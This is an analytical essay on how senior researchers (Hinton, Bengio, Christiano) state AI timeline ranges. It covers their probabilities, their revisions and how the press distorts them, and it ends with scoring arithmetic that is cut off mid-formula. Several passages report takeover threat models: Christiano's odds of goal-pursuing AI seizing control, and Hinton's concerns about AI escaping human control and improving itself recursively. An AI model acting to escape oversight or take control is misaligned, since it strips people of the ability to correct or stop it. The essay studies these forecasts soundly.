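# Wide timeline ranges in senior scientists' warnings about AI

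## What a timeline range says, and the two questions asked of it

Since 2023, some of the most senior researchers in artificial intelligence have warned that machines may soon match or surpass human intelligence, and several have given a range of years instead of a date. Two of the earliest warnings used the same range. On May 3, 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers, wrote on Twitter, "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence." That August, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio estimated that AI would reach human level in "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence".

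Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped build the technology they warn about. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep neural networks, as ACM SIGAI reported in *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). Hinton has since won a Nobel Prize in Physics, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced in *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024). Bengio is the most-cited living scientist in any field and chairs the International AI Safety Report, according to his website. Governments want to hear from them. In November 2026, Hinton joined the European Union's leaders in Dublin to discuss AI, as Euronews reported in *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026).

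The two statements commit the speakers to different things, though they look alike. Bengio put a 90% chance on human-level AI arriving between August 2028 and August 2043, which leaves 10% for every other outcome, including "never". Hinton gave no probability. He added that he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people, and that nobody really knows, "which is why we should worry now". If no such machine exists when 2043 ends, both predictions will have failed, but Bengio called his 90% likely, while Hinton expressed doubt about his when he made it.

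### The four elements of a timeline statement

A timeline is an estimate of how long it will be until AI reaches a stated level of ability or effect. A complete timeline specifies a target event, a starting date, a span and a probability. If the speaker leaves one out, even attentive listeners can interpret the claim differently.

The target event is what a timeline predicts, and in this debate it is usually human-level AI or superintelligence. Human-level AI, which many people call artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work. An example would be a single system that could do the desk work of an accountant, a translator and a programmer as well as people in those jobs. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost all cognitive work, such as a system that outdid the best research group in every science. Bengio's estimate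 was for human-level AI. Hinton was asked about AI becoming smarter than a human, which could mean either.

Bengio expected superhuman AI to follow human-level AI more or less automatically. Repeating one of Hinton's arguments, he wrote that digital machines calculate exactly and share what they have learned far faster than people can, since human speech carries only about 39 bits a second. That expectation may be why people so easily replace one event with the other when they retell the estimates. The Future of Life Institute wrote in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* that both men expect superintelligence "in as little as five years". Compared with the 2023 statements, that sentence changes Bengio's event from human-level AI to superintelligence and leaves out the upper end of both men's ranges, Bengio's 90% confidence, and Hinton's doubt.

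In surveys that ask about more than one event, the forecasts can differ by decades. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) asked machine learning researchers when AI would have an even chance of outperforming humans in all tasks, and their forecast was 45 years. For automating all human jobs, which many readers would take for the same thing, it was 120 years. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) polled people at three AI conferences in 2018. Their median forecast for a 50% chance was 25 years when the question was about AI doing 90% of human tasks, and 50 years when it was about 99%. The dates in both surveys are now of historical interest, but the gaps between the answers still matter because speakers today differ just as much in which event they mean.

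Anyone judging the range will soon have to say where they set the bar for "human-level" AI. In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Hinton and Bengio, published a paper on the automation of AI research. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that the paper cites figures from the AI developer Anthropic. AI wrote over 80% of approved code there by May 2026, and the share of research and development work that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Somebody with a low bar could declare human-level AI before August 2028, when Bengio's range begins. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines "transformative AI" as machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans, without help. Somebody who uses that definition could wait a good deal longer. Bengio's post contains no test for "human-level",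 so even the more exact of the two 2023 statements is imprecise on this point.

When a range is given as a number of years without a starting date, the calendar years it covers depend on when the reader starts counting. In June 2026 a Chinese commentator, 立平坐看云起 (2026), in *他从一个技术推动者转变为人类未来的警示者*, presented Hinton's warning as one about the next 5 to 20 years and did not say when Hinton had made the estimate. A reader who counts from 2026 gets 2031 to 2046, three years later than the 2028 to 2043 that Hinton's own 2023 post implies, although nobody has changed their mind. Speakers can cause the same shift by repeating the same number of years at a later date. The repeated range may reflect new evidence or habit, and the audience cannot tell which unless the speaker says so.

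The span can be a point date or a range. A point date is a single year or deadline. The September 2026 paper gives one for a fairly narrow event, citing some extrapolations, which it calls tentative, that suggest AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. A range has an earliest and a latest time, such as "5 to 20 years", with or without a probability. It is a 90% interval if the speaker thinks it has a 90% chance of containing the true date. Bengio's range is a 90% interval, but Hinton's is not. Some warnings have no span. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton, at a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026, conceded that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed. This tells listeners that his estimate has moved earlier but gives them no years to plan with.

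Probability is the element that speakers most easily replace with an adjective. At the same event, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. The predicted event is reasonably clear, the date of the lecture fixes the start, and three years is a short span. But "high" could mean 15% to a listener thinking of extinction and 70% to one used to weather forecasts. Hinton has sometimes been more exact. *Čuveni nobelovac* (Benčić, 2026) reported that he told the BBC's Newsnight he did not think 10% was an unreasonable estimate of the risk of AI causing human extinction within ten years. Analytics India Magazine also quoted him as giving "a probability of 0.5" that AI gets smarter than people in the next 20 years. If he held that view at the same time as his estimate of 5 to 20 years, the range contains at most half of his probability,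 far less than Bengio's nine-tenths.

Reporting can change the event and the probability while the number of years stays the same. Ahead of Hinton's appearance in Dublin, *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026) told Danish readers in its headline that AI "will kill us" in three years. *Yapay Zeka Kontrolü Üç Yılda Kaybedilebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) covered the same appearance for Turkish readers, with a headline saying that control of AI could be lost in three years. The first headline treats everyone's death as certain, while the second treats a loss of control as possible, and neither can substitute for Hinton's own words.

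### Wide ranges and vague statements

A wide range is imprecise, while a statement is vague when its event, starting date or probability is unclear. People often confuse the two, and a critic who calls "5 to 20 years" meaningless may be objecting to either.

A forecast that gives a 90% chance of between 5 and 40 millimetres of rain in Dublin tomorrow is imprecise but clear, because anyone with a rain gauge can check tomorrow evening whether the total fell in that range. "Heavy rain is likely soon" sounds bolder but can't be checked with a gauge. Bengio's statement resembles the first forecast, except that it gives no test for human-level AI. Christiano's covers a far narrower span but is vaguer. Even a single date can be vague. If AI still cannot run a research project lasting months by mid-2028, the September 2026 paper will hardly have been refuted, because "could" and "tentative" leave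 open how likely its authors thought that milestone was.

The width of a timeline range shows how much the speaker doesn't know about the world, whereas vagueness leaves the audience unsure what the speaker meant. A scientist can quickly fix vagueness by adding a date and a number, but narrowing a range honestly takes evidence that may not exist. Vagueness can therefore protect a speaker in a way that has nothing to do with ranges, and any comparison of ranges with point dates has to separate that protection from the protection a wide range gives.

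### Credibility and policy force

The first question about these ranges is whether they protect a warning's credibility better than a single date would. Credibility means how far an audience believes a speaker and will go on believing after the outcome is known. Hinton would keep his credibility with someone who took him seriously in 2023, sees no superhuman machine in 2031 and still listens to his next warning.

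The other question is whether the width of the range weakens the case for action. It concerns a warning's policy force, meaning how far the warning changes what governments or voters support or do. Hinton, for instance, wants developers of the most advanced AI to prove their products safe before release, much as drug companies must, according to 虎嗅网's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告：人类可能只剩一两年准备时间* (2026). His warnings would have policy force if they led a legislature to write such a rule, but not if they only drew applause from an audience.

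The two questions may have different answers. If Bengio had named 2030, anyone could check his prediction at the start of 2031, and people would bring up a miss in later debates. Because his range runs to 2043, he avoids that embarrassment for a long time. But for an official deciding on a budget, the same fifteen years cover three or four terms of a typical parliament. The range doesn't specify when a law must be in force, so the official could use it as an excuse to wait.

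Bengio drew on a story from nuclear physics. By Leo Szilard's account, in 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought it conservative to play that possibility down. Szilard thought it conservative to assume that the reaction would happen and to take every precaution. Bengio took from this a lesson he credits to Allan Dafoe, that caution in scientific inquiry means not claiming what one cannot support, and caution in decision-making means taking precautions while still uncertain. On this view, a wide timeline range does not weaken the case for policy action, provided that officials reason as Szilard did, which would have to be shown with evidence.

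The urgency of a warning also seems to depend less on the width of its range than on where the near end lies and whether the audience pays attention to it. "18 to 20 years" is much more precise than "5 to 20 years", but it gives an official far better grounds for waiting. A range may not help credibility either. Listeners may take it as a sign of ignorance or evasion, in which case it could make the warning both less credible and less urgent.

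A speaker can also give a deadline for action without a date for the event. Hinton did so twice in the autumn of 2026. After a closed meeting at the US Capitol on September 16, he said there was "a year maybe" left to set limits on AI, Fourlis (2026) reported in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. In a podcast interview published in October, he spoke of one or two years to prepare regulation, 虎嗅网 reported. Such a deadline can be short even when the range for the event is wide, because the preparations have to be finished before the earliest date in that range. But if the autumn of 2027 comes with no limits and no disaster, part of the public will probably count that as a failed prediction, although Hinton was not predicting when the disaster would come.

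### The kinds of evidence

A range can affect a scientist's credibility both before and after the outcome is known, and the two cases need different evidence. Experiments on trust can show whether people believe an expert who gives a range as readily as one who gives a single figure. Evidence about credibility afterwards comes from working out when a range counts as wrong and from the histories of earlier scientific warnings whose dates have passed. The ranges examined here come from the public statements of Hinton, Bengio and others. On policy force, experiments can vary the timing of a threat and measure support for action, and the policy record shows what governments did with the ranges they heard. Experiments isolate the effect of the wording, but respondents have nothing at stake when they answer. Historical cases do involve real stakes, though the wording of the warning is only one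 of many causes of what happened.

Voters also have their own timelines. *When Will AI Transform Society?*, a 2025 study of the Swedish public, found expectations that matched neither the probabilities of the people it calls AI catastrophists nor those of AI progressives. A warning that gives a range therefore reaches people who already have a rough date in mind or have decided that there is none.

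Direct tests of AI timeline ranges are scarce. A survey experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), comes closest. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three messages, which dated job losses from transformative AI to 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the messages made people more worried about technological unemployment. Nearer dates generally did not worry them more than distant ones, and no message changed support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Each message gave a single date, so the experiment is evidence about the effect of moving a warning's date by thirty years, not the effect of giving a range.

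## What Hinton, Bengio and other senior scientists have said since 2023

Hinton's "5 to 20 years" replaced a much longer estimate. At the start of May 2023, he told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. In a CBS interview that March, he had put his earlier estimate for "general purpose AI" at 20 to 50 years and said he now thought it might be 20 years or less. When the interviewer asked whether five years was a silly idea, Hinton would not completely rule it out. Less than six weeks later, he gave five years as the low end of his range.

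His two accounts of the old estimate differ by ten years at the lower end, and he didn't say when he had last believed either. By both accounts, he had cut the estimate sharply. He said that for years he had built computer models of learning to understand the brain, assuming that the brain learned better than the models did. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, helped change his mind. By his estimate, it had about a trillion connections, compared with a hundred trillion in a human brain, yet it held far more knowledge than any one person. He concluded that backpropagation, which trains a neural network by adjusting its connections to reduce its errors, might be a better way to learn than the brain's. He also pointed out that 10,000 copies of one model can each train on different data and then pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their connections.

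Both arguments are reasons to expect smarter machines, and to expect them sooner than he had, but neither gives a reason to choose 5 years over 3, or 20 over 35. This fits his remark that he had little confidence in the numbers.

Bengio described a similar change of mind in his August 2023 post. He had thought human-level AI plausible but "decades to centuries away". When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him. GPT-4 then did better at deliberate reasoning, which he thought such systems lacked. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had changed little in the basic design and had mainly used more computing power, longer training or better data. He had also spent over two years on a method of his own that might close the remaining gap. Both considerations made it hard for him to keep thinking that human-level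 AI could be centuries away.

Right after giving his range, he asked what would follow if the true figure was just a few years. Later in the post he warned that more powerful AI could make catastrophic outcomes possible "within a few years", through carelessness, malice or loss of control. The post therefore gives a range and a probability for human-level AI, but a shorter and much vaguer timeline for catastrophe.

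The September 2026 paper that Bengio and Hinton both signed gives a tentative date of mid-2028 for months-long AI research projects. That is just before August 2028, when Bengio's 2023 range begins, which suggests that he now takes the early years of that range seriously. The date is not, however, a new estimate of human-level AI by either man.

### Hinton's estimates from 2024 to 2026

In June 2024, Hinton saw a 50-50 chance of AI becoming more intelligent than people within 20 years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*. Despite this uncertainty, he said in the same interview that he wanted AI companies to spend 20 to 30% of their computing resources on studying how such an intelligence might escape human control, and to do the experiments while AI was still slightly less smart than people.

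That December, Hinton told BBC Radio 4's Today programme that there was a "10% to 20%" chance of AI leading to human extinction within three decades, *‘Godfather of AI’ Demands Strict Regulations* reports. When CBS asked him in March 2023 for the odds of extinction without a deadline, he had put them "somewhere between 1% and 100%".

CBS interviewed Hinton again in April 2025. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reported that he expected superintelligence in 4 to 19 years and saw "a good chance" of it within 10. He said that AI had developed even faster than he had expected. He was particularly worried by agents, AI systems that act in the world as well as answer questions, and struck by models that could now reason by reading back their own words. He repeated his estimate of 10 to 20%, this time for AI taking control from people and with no date attached, and called it "just a wild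 guess". Because people might survive a takeover, the estimate now covered a broader event than extinction.

In August 2025 the moderator of the AI4 conference in Las Vegas asked Hinton how close the world was to AI that "vastly outsmarts humans". According to the business magazine Worth, he said that most experts expected it in five to 20 years, that it could be just a few years, and that five to 20 was "a reasonable bet". The range was now partly other experts' view and partly his own. Worth also quotes him as giving "maybe five, maybe ten years" until AI surpasses people in most domains. That is a lower bar, so the earlier date is consistent with his longer range.

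By May 2026, Hinton was predicting particular abilities. He said at a company event in New York that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). He reasoned that in a closed system such as mathematics, AI can make its own conjectures, test them and learn from the failures, much as the Go program AlphaGo overtook people once it generated its own training games. He expected matching Einstein to take longer, but thought people might see "things like that" in the next 20 years. By November, Christiano was pointing to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*), which made Hinton's ten-year estimate for mathematics look too long.

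Most of Hinton's statements that autumn concerned other events. He twice said politicians had a year or two to set rules, but he did not say when the danger itself would come. In an interview with the Guardian in early November, he said that AI could cause a large accident within a year, such as a temporary failure of financial systems or electricity grids. Humanity would learn within a decade, if not sooner, whether it could manage the risks, according to Williams (2026), in *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence*. Later that month he told Channel 4 News that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, adds that he thought AI was close to recursive self-improvement, the stage when it develops its own next version without human help.

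### Christiano's three years and Hinton's ten

Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series that Hinton hosts in Toronto, on November 9 to 11, 2026, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, used to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes enough of the first lecture to make Christiano's "high risk" of a takeover within three years much clearer.

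Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He found it hard to say how high the risk was. He thought a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible, and he hoped governments would slow it enough to make a takeover less likely. He said much of the risk was further in the future, but there was already "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months".

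Christiano was more exact about the near term a week later, when Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him for the chance of a takeover in the next six to 12 months. He said it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year, and significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. These figures are compatible with the lecture, since a 50% risk spread evenly over three years would put about 21% in the first year, which fits "significantly more than a 10% risk". Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the OpenAI Foundation.

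Other researchers also shortened their timelines that month. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, said he was doing so again because "monumentally transformative things" might well happen within months. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), he wrote that Christiano's interview had pushed him further that way, although he noted that Christiano had called timelines highly uncertain.

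Shortly before Hinton met European leaders in Dublin, the press reported his reaction to Christiano's lectures. He said he had been telling people that AI would get smarter than them, perhaps within 10 years, and was frightened to hear at the lectures that it might happen within the next 18 months. Sanganee printed these remarks in Danish, citing the Telegraph. The 18-month figure falls between the two spans that Wells quoted from the first lecture. It seems to refer to AI becoming smarter than people, whereas Christiano's three years referred to a takeover. Hinton was reporting Christiano's estimate and his own reaction to it, and did not say that he now shared the estimate.

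The table lists these statements in date order, along with a remark Hinton made on the television programme 60 Minutes in October 2023. The calendar years come from adding each span to the date of its statement.

| Date | Speaker | Target event | Span | Stated confidence | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | Hinton | AI smarter than people | 30 to 50 years or longer | None | No starting date |
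| Before 2023 | Bengio | Human-level AI | Decades to centuries | None | No starting date |
| March 2023 | Hinton | General-purpose AI | 20 years or less | "May be" | By 2043 |
| May 2023 | Hinton | AI smarter than a human | 5 to 20 years | "Without much confidence" | 2028 to 2043 |
| August 2023 | Bengio | Human-level AI | 5 to 20 years | 90% | 2028 to 2043 |
| October 2023 | Hinton | Chatbots that reason better than people | 5 years | "May well" | 2028 |
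| June 2024 | Hinton | AI more intelligent than people | Within 20 years | 50% | By 2044 |
| December 2024 | Hinton | Human extinction through AI | Within 30 years | 10 to 20% | By 2054 |
| April 2025 | Hinton | Superintelligence | 4 to 19 years | None | 2029 to 2044 |
| April 2025 | Hinton | Superintelligence | 10 years or less | "A good chance" | By 2035 |
| August 2025 | Hinton | AI that vastly outsmarts people | 5 to 20 years | "A reasonable bet" | 2030 to 2045 |
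| May 2026 | Hinton | AI better than the best mathematicians | Within 10 years | None | By 2036 |
| May 2026 | Hinton | AI on Einstein's level | About 20 years | "I think" | By 2046 |
| November 2026 | Hinton | Large accident caused by AI | Within a year | "Could" | By late 2027 |
| November 2026 | Hinton | AI smarter than people | Within 10 years | "Perhaps" | By 2036 |
| November 2026 | Christiano | AI takeover | Within 3 years | "High"; about 50% at full speed | By late 2029 |
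| November 2026 | Christiano | AI takeover | Within a year | About 10%; more at full speed | By late 2027 |
| November 2026 | Christiano | Superintelligence | Within a year | About 33% without a slowdown | By late 2027 |

### Which changes were real revisions

A speaker has revised a timeline if they give different calendar years for the same event at roughly the same confidence. By this definition, Hinton and Bengio both made their largest revisions in or shortly before 2023. Hinton moved the near end of his estimate at least 15 years earlier, or 25 years earlier if his May account of the old estimate is correct. Bengio's revision was probably larger, since his old estimate ran to centuries.

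Hinton's next real change came in April 2025, when he gave a "good chance" of superintelligence within 10 years. In June 2024 he had given even odds by 2044. If "a good chance" also means roughly even odds, he moved his estimate forward by about nine years in ten months. If it means one in three, the change was smaller. He named agents and better reasoning as advances that had surprised him. His estimate of extinction risk also seems to have risen. His earlier figure of 10 to 20% over thirty years, spread evenly, is about 3.5 to 7% over the first ten. By 2026 the press was quoting him as calling 10% over ten years a reasonable figure.

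Counted from April 2025, Hinton's range of "4 to 19 years" covers 2029 to 2044, a year later at both ends than the "5 to 20" he gave in May 2023. Two years had passed, so keeping to the 2023 forecast would have meant saying 3 to 18, but he seems to have taken only one year off. PPC Land called the new range a significant acceleration on the earlier one, presumably because the numbers were smaller.

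Four months later in Las Vegas, he returned to a range of 5 to 20 years, which by then meant 2030 to 2045, two years later than the same range had meant in 2023. The ten years he mentioned in November 2026 also gave a later date, late 2036, compared with 2035 for ten years counted from April 2025.

A scientist can have a good reason to repeat a range. The expected wait for a radioactive atom to decay stays the same however long it has already lasted, because its chance of decaying in the next hour doesn't change. Someone who saw the arrival of superintelligence in that way should say "5 to 20 years" every year until it comes. But Hinton told CBS that AI was developing faster than he had expected, which should bring the predicted dates closer. As far as Worth reported, Hinton gave the audience in Las Vegas no reason for a later window, except possibly his joke about GPT-5. Habit is a more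 likely explanation, especially since 5 and 20 are round numbers and he was partly summarising what other experts thought.

The drift in dates matters far more at the near end of the range than at the far end. An official planning for 2043 loses little if the true figure is 2045. But the near end of Hinton's May 2023 range was May 2028, while that of his August 2025 range was August 2030. When he said in November 2026 that Christiano's 18 months frightened him, the first date was just under 18 months away and the second almost four years. Anyone who had followed only the number of years would have thought Christiano was contradicting Hinton outright, even though Christiano's estimate ended almost exactly when Hinton's first range began, in the spring of 2028.

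Journalists restate ranges too. In June 2026 Lichtenberg wrote that Hinton believed there was a 10 to 20% chance of extinction "within 30 years", repeating figures from the BBC interview of December 2024. A reader who counts from the article gets 2056 instead of 2054. Lichtenberg also wrote that AI would overtake human intelligence within Hinton's remaining lifetime. That gives no number of years, but it sounds much shorter than 20 years because Hinton was 78.

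### Statements beside their headlines

Hinton and Bengio have both publicly objected to headlines about their remarks. In May 2023 Hinton called a headline by the Canadian broadcaster CBC dishonest because it paired his warning that AI could wipe out humans with a journalist's remark about money to be made. Bengio began his August 2023 post by denying a BBC headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers on AI.

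Individual cases can show which part of a statement changed, and sometimes who changed it. But a dozen headlines, most of them picked because they retell one of these warnings, cannot show how often the press distorts a range. To measure that, someone would have to collect all the coverage of a single statement and count the reports that kept its range and its probability.

The 60 Minutes remark is the easiest to trace because a transcript exists. The interviewer, Scott Pelley, asked whether GPT-4 understood what it was told, and Hinton said it did. Pelley then asked about five years' time, and Hinton answered that it "may well be able to reason better than us", according to CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). Pelley chose the five years, and Hinton's answer was only about reasoning. CBS News' own written summary, *The risks and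 promise of artificial intelligence*, made a small change, from "may well" to "a good chance". Three days after the broadcast, *'Godfather of AI,' ex-Google researcher* (2023) stated that AI "could outsmart humans" in five years' time. "Could" is, if anything, weaker than "may well", but the claim now covered intelligence as a whole. Readers who first met Hinton's views there would have learned the 2028 date but not that his estimate ran to 2043.

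Nolan's article on the second CBS interview, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, similarly reported Hinton's estimate of "10 years or less" but left out his range of 4 to 19 years. It also said the estimate was for artificial general intelligence with humanlike abilities, whereas PPC Land had written of superintelligence. Hinton did say "10 years or less", and it was the newer and more informative half of his answer, but without the range readers can't see how unsure he was.

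Some headlines have left out either the odds or the years that Hinton gave. After the BBC radio interview, the headline of Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024) said that AI could destroy humanity in the next 30 years, but omitted his 10 to 20% estimate, which implies at least an 80% chance that humanity survives that period. BNN Bloomberg had put the 50-50 chance in its headline that June and left out the 20 years. Lichtenberg's 2026 headline said that beings much smarter than people were coming "soon", although Hinton had allowed about 20 years for an AI Einstein in the talk it covered.

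Reports of the Guardian interview of November 2026 gave different deadlines within days. Williams wrote that the large accident could come within the next year, which means by November 2027. The headline gave the date as "By 2027", which many people would take to mean before New Year's Day, eight weeks after publication. Szily (2026), in *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót*, apparently drawing on the same interview, reported in Hungarian that Hinton expected the first worldwide act of AI sabotage within 14 months, which means by the beginning of January 2028. All three versions could go back to a remark about the end of 2027. The Hungarian headline also presented as an expectation what Williams had reported as a possibility.

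In its coverage of Dublin, the Danish newspaper B.T. claimed in a headline that AI "will kill us" in three years. Sanganee quoted Hinton's 10 years and Christiano's 18 months in the article below, but the text never mentions three years. That was Christiano's horizon for a high risk of takeover, and the headline attributed it to Hinton and changed the takeover to everyone's death. The Telegraph had probably already attributed the three years to Hinton, since the web address of its article, which B.T. links to, contains "could kill" and "three years" and names the godfather of AI as the person giving the warning. B.T. changed "could" to "will". The mix-up is easier to understand because Hinton did intend to bring Christiano's warning to the summit, according to Sanganee.

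Other newspapers handled the same event with more care. Daily The Patriot's *AI could cause the end of humanity in the next 3 years* (2026) kept "could", though it too presented the three years as the warning of one leading scientist, Hinton. The headline of Burne's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (2026) included the condition "if artificial intelligence cannot be controlled" and gave no date. It was fair to Hinton, but readers could not learn from it whether he meant next year or the 2040s.

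Wells quoted Christiano carefully, but the quotations ran under the line that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano had said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The most likely cause can still have a probability well below 50%, as heart disease does for most people today, so "probably" is a stronger claim than his. Patel chose a title saying that the world "could be 12 months away" from AIs able to overthrow the government. The title omits the one-in-three odds but describes the event correctly, since the AI would have the ability and might not use it.

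Constantin's headline on the same interview is the most exact, putting the takeover risk for the next year at "about 10%". But the editing made Christiano sound surer than he was. He had said that the risk was more like 10% than 1%, which suggests he was choosing between orders of magnitude, and that it would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead.

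## When a range can be shown wrong: the arithmetic

Bengio's August 2023 statement is the easiest of these to turn into numbers because it gives both a range of years and a probability. But the 90% applies to the whole range, and Bengio did not say how likely any particular year was. A reader first has to assume how that probability is spread over the years to judge whether he was wrong if no human-level AI exists in December 2026.

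### Turning the 90% into a curve

Bengio did not say how he would split the other 10% between arrival before year 5 and arrival after year 20. For a central 90% interval, the statistician Gneiting puts 5% below the lower end and 5% above the upper end.

The curve also needs a shape. A common choice for waiting times is the lognormal, a bell curve for the logarithm of the time. It rules out negative times and has a long tail towards late dates. It is also symmetric in ratios, so a wait of more than twice the median is exactly as likely as a wait of less than half the median.

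The median is the midpoint between 5 and 20 years on a logarithmic scale, which is 10 years, since 10 is twice 5 and 20 is twice 10. Half the probability therefore falls before August 2033. The ends of the range also give the spread, sigma. In any bell curve, 5% of the probability lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. The distance from the middle to the upper end is ln 20 − ln 10, which equals ln 2, or 0.693, and dividing that by 1.645 gives a sigma of about 0.42.

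Dividing ln(t/10) by 0.42 gives the number of standard deviations between t and the middle of the distribution, and a normal table converts that number into the chance of arrival within t years. December 2026 is three years and four months after Bengio's post, so t is 3.33. The logarithm of 0.333 is −1.10, and dividing it by 0.42 puts that date 2.6 standard deviations below the middle, so the chance of arrival by then is about 0.5%.

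| Human-level AI by | Years after the post | Chance on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 3.3 | 0.5% |
| August 2028 | 5 | 5% |
| August 2030 | 7 | 20% |
| August 2033 | 10 | 50% |
| August 2038 | 15 | 83% |
| August 2043 | 20 | 95% |

Three years without human-level AI would hardly test the claim. Someone who believed this curve gave a 99.5% chance that there would be none by December 2026, and someone who thinks it will never come gave 100%, so its absence is almost no evidence for one view over the other.

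The lognormal shape is an assumption, and Bengio may not have had anything like it in mind. If he meant 1% before year 5 and 9% after year 20, the median moves to about 12 years. If he meant 9% before year 5 and 1% after year 20, it is a little over 8. The figure for December 2026 stays below 1% in both cases. No shape can push it above 10%, because that date falls before year 5 and he left only 10% for everything outside years 5 to 20. The assumption therefore matters a good deal for the early 2030s and very little for the years that have passed.

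Bengio's range is also narrower than its reputation suggests. The middle 80% of the curve runs from about 6 to 17 years, a span of 11. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, has an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050, according to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His curve peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The philosopher Toby Ord, who argues in the same essay for broad timelines, has an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Neither man is forecasting quite the same event as Bengio, but both put substantial probability outside the "5 to 20 years" that some people complain covers everything.

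### How much a miss would count

A forecast can be shown wrong if some possible outcome would be very surprising were the forecast sound. For Bengio, that outcome is no human-level AI by August 2043, which had a 5% chance on the curve and at most 10% on any curve that fits his words. Hinton's statement of June 2024 is much harder to show wrong. He gave even odds that AI would overtake people within 20 years, so it would not be surprising if AI had not done so by June 2044.

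Suppose a listener thinks Bengio's curve and "not in this century" are equally likely to be right. If nothing has arrived by August 2043, she should favour the second view by 20 to 1, because the chance of no arrival by then is 100% under that view and 5% under Bengio's curve. If she had compared Hinton's 2024 statement with the same view, the odds after 20 years without an arrival would be only 2 to 1. An early arrival wouldn't show Hinton's statement wrong either, since next week is also "within 20 years". His May 2023 range has two ends but no probability, so nobody can do this calculation for it.

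Someone who gives well-calibrated 90% intervals for a hundred different events should miss about ten of them, so one miss would not prove that Bengio was a bad forecaster. Checking calibration means counting such misses across many events, and the arrival of human-level AI is a single event that may never happen.

Christiano's forecasts are also hard to show wrong. He put the chance of a takeover within a year at roughly 10%, so he expected the year to pass without one. Three years without a takeover would count more against his 50% forecast for that period, but that forecast applies only if AI development continues as fast as possible. If governments slow it down and no takeover has happened by November 2029, none of his numerical forecasts will have been shown wrong. The more his warning influences governments, the less anyone will learn from the outcome about whether it was right. Wells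 reports that he also told his Toronto audience that "the risk remains exceptionally high" even with a slowdown, but that is a vague commitment.

### Why a restated range may never face a test

If Bengio still believed the same curve in December 2026, he would cut off the part covering the years that had passed, scale the rest up to 100%, and get a new 90% interval of roughly 2 to 17 years.

If he instead repeated "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence", his forecast would have changed a lot even though the wording had not. The old curve puts the chance of human-level AI between December 2026 and December 2031 at about 33%, while the restated range would put it at 5%.

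Comparing AI's arrival to the decay of a radioactive atom, which has the same chance of happening every year, could justify repeating a range like Hinton's, which has no probability attached. It can't justify giving a range like Bengio's, which has 90% attached, even once. Under a constant yearly chance, the probability of arrival between years 5 and 20 is highest when that chance is about 9%, and even then it is only 47%, with about 37% before year 5 and 16% after year 20.

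Restating a range also pushes back its end date. If Hinton repeated his range every year, each new version would have 20 years left to run, and an audience that remembered only the latest one would never see it expire.

If the event comes, it will come within a year of his latest statement, in which he put it at least five years away. The near end of every range he gave in the last five years will then have been too late, while ranges he gave before that may have been right. A supporter could quote the oldest statement and a critic the newest. To settle the matter, they would have to judge each statement from the date he made it.

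### The price of width

A forecaster could avoid almost any miss by saying "0 to 100 years", so a fair comparison of ranges has to charge for width as well as for error. Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, describe a rule that does both, the interval score. For a range from l to u and an event that comes at time x, the penalty is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which x falls outside the range).

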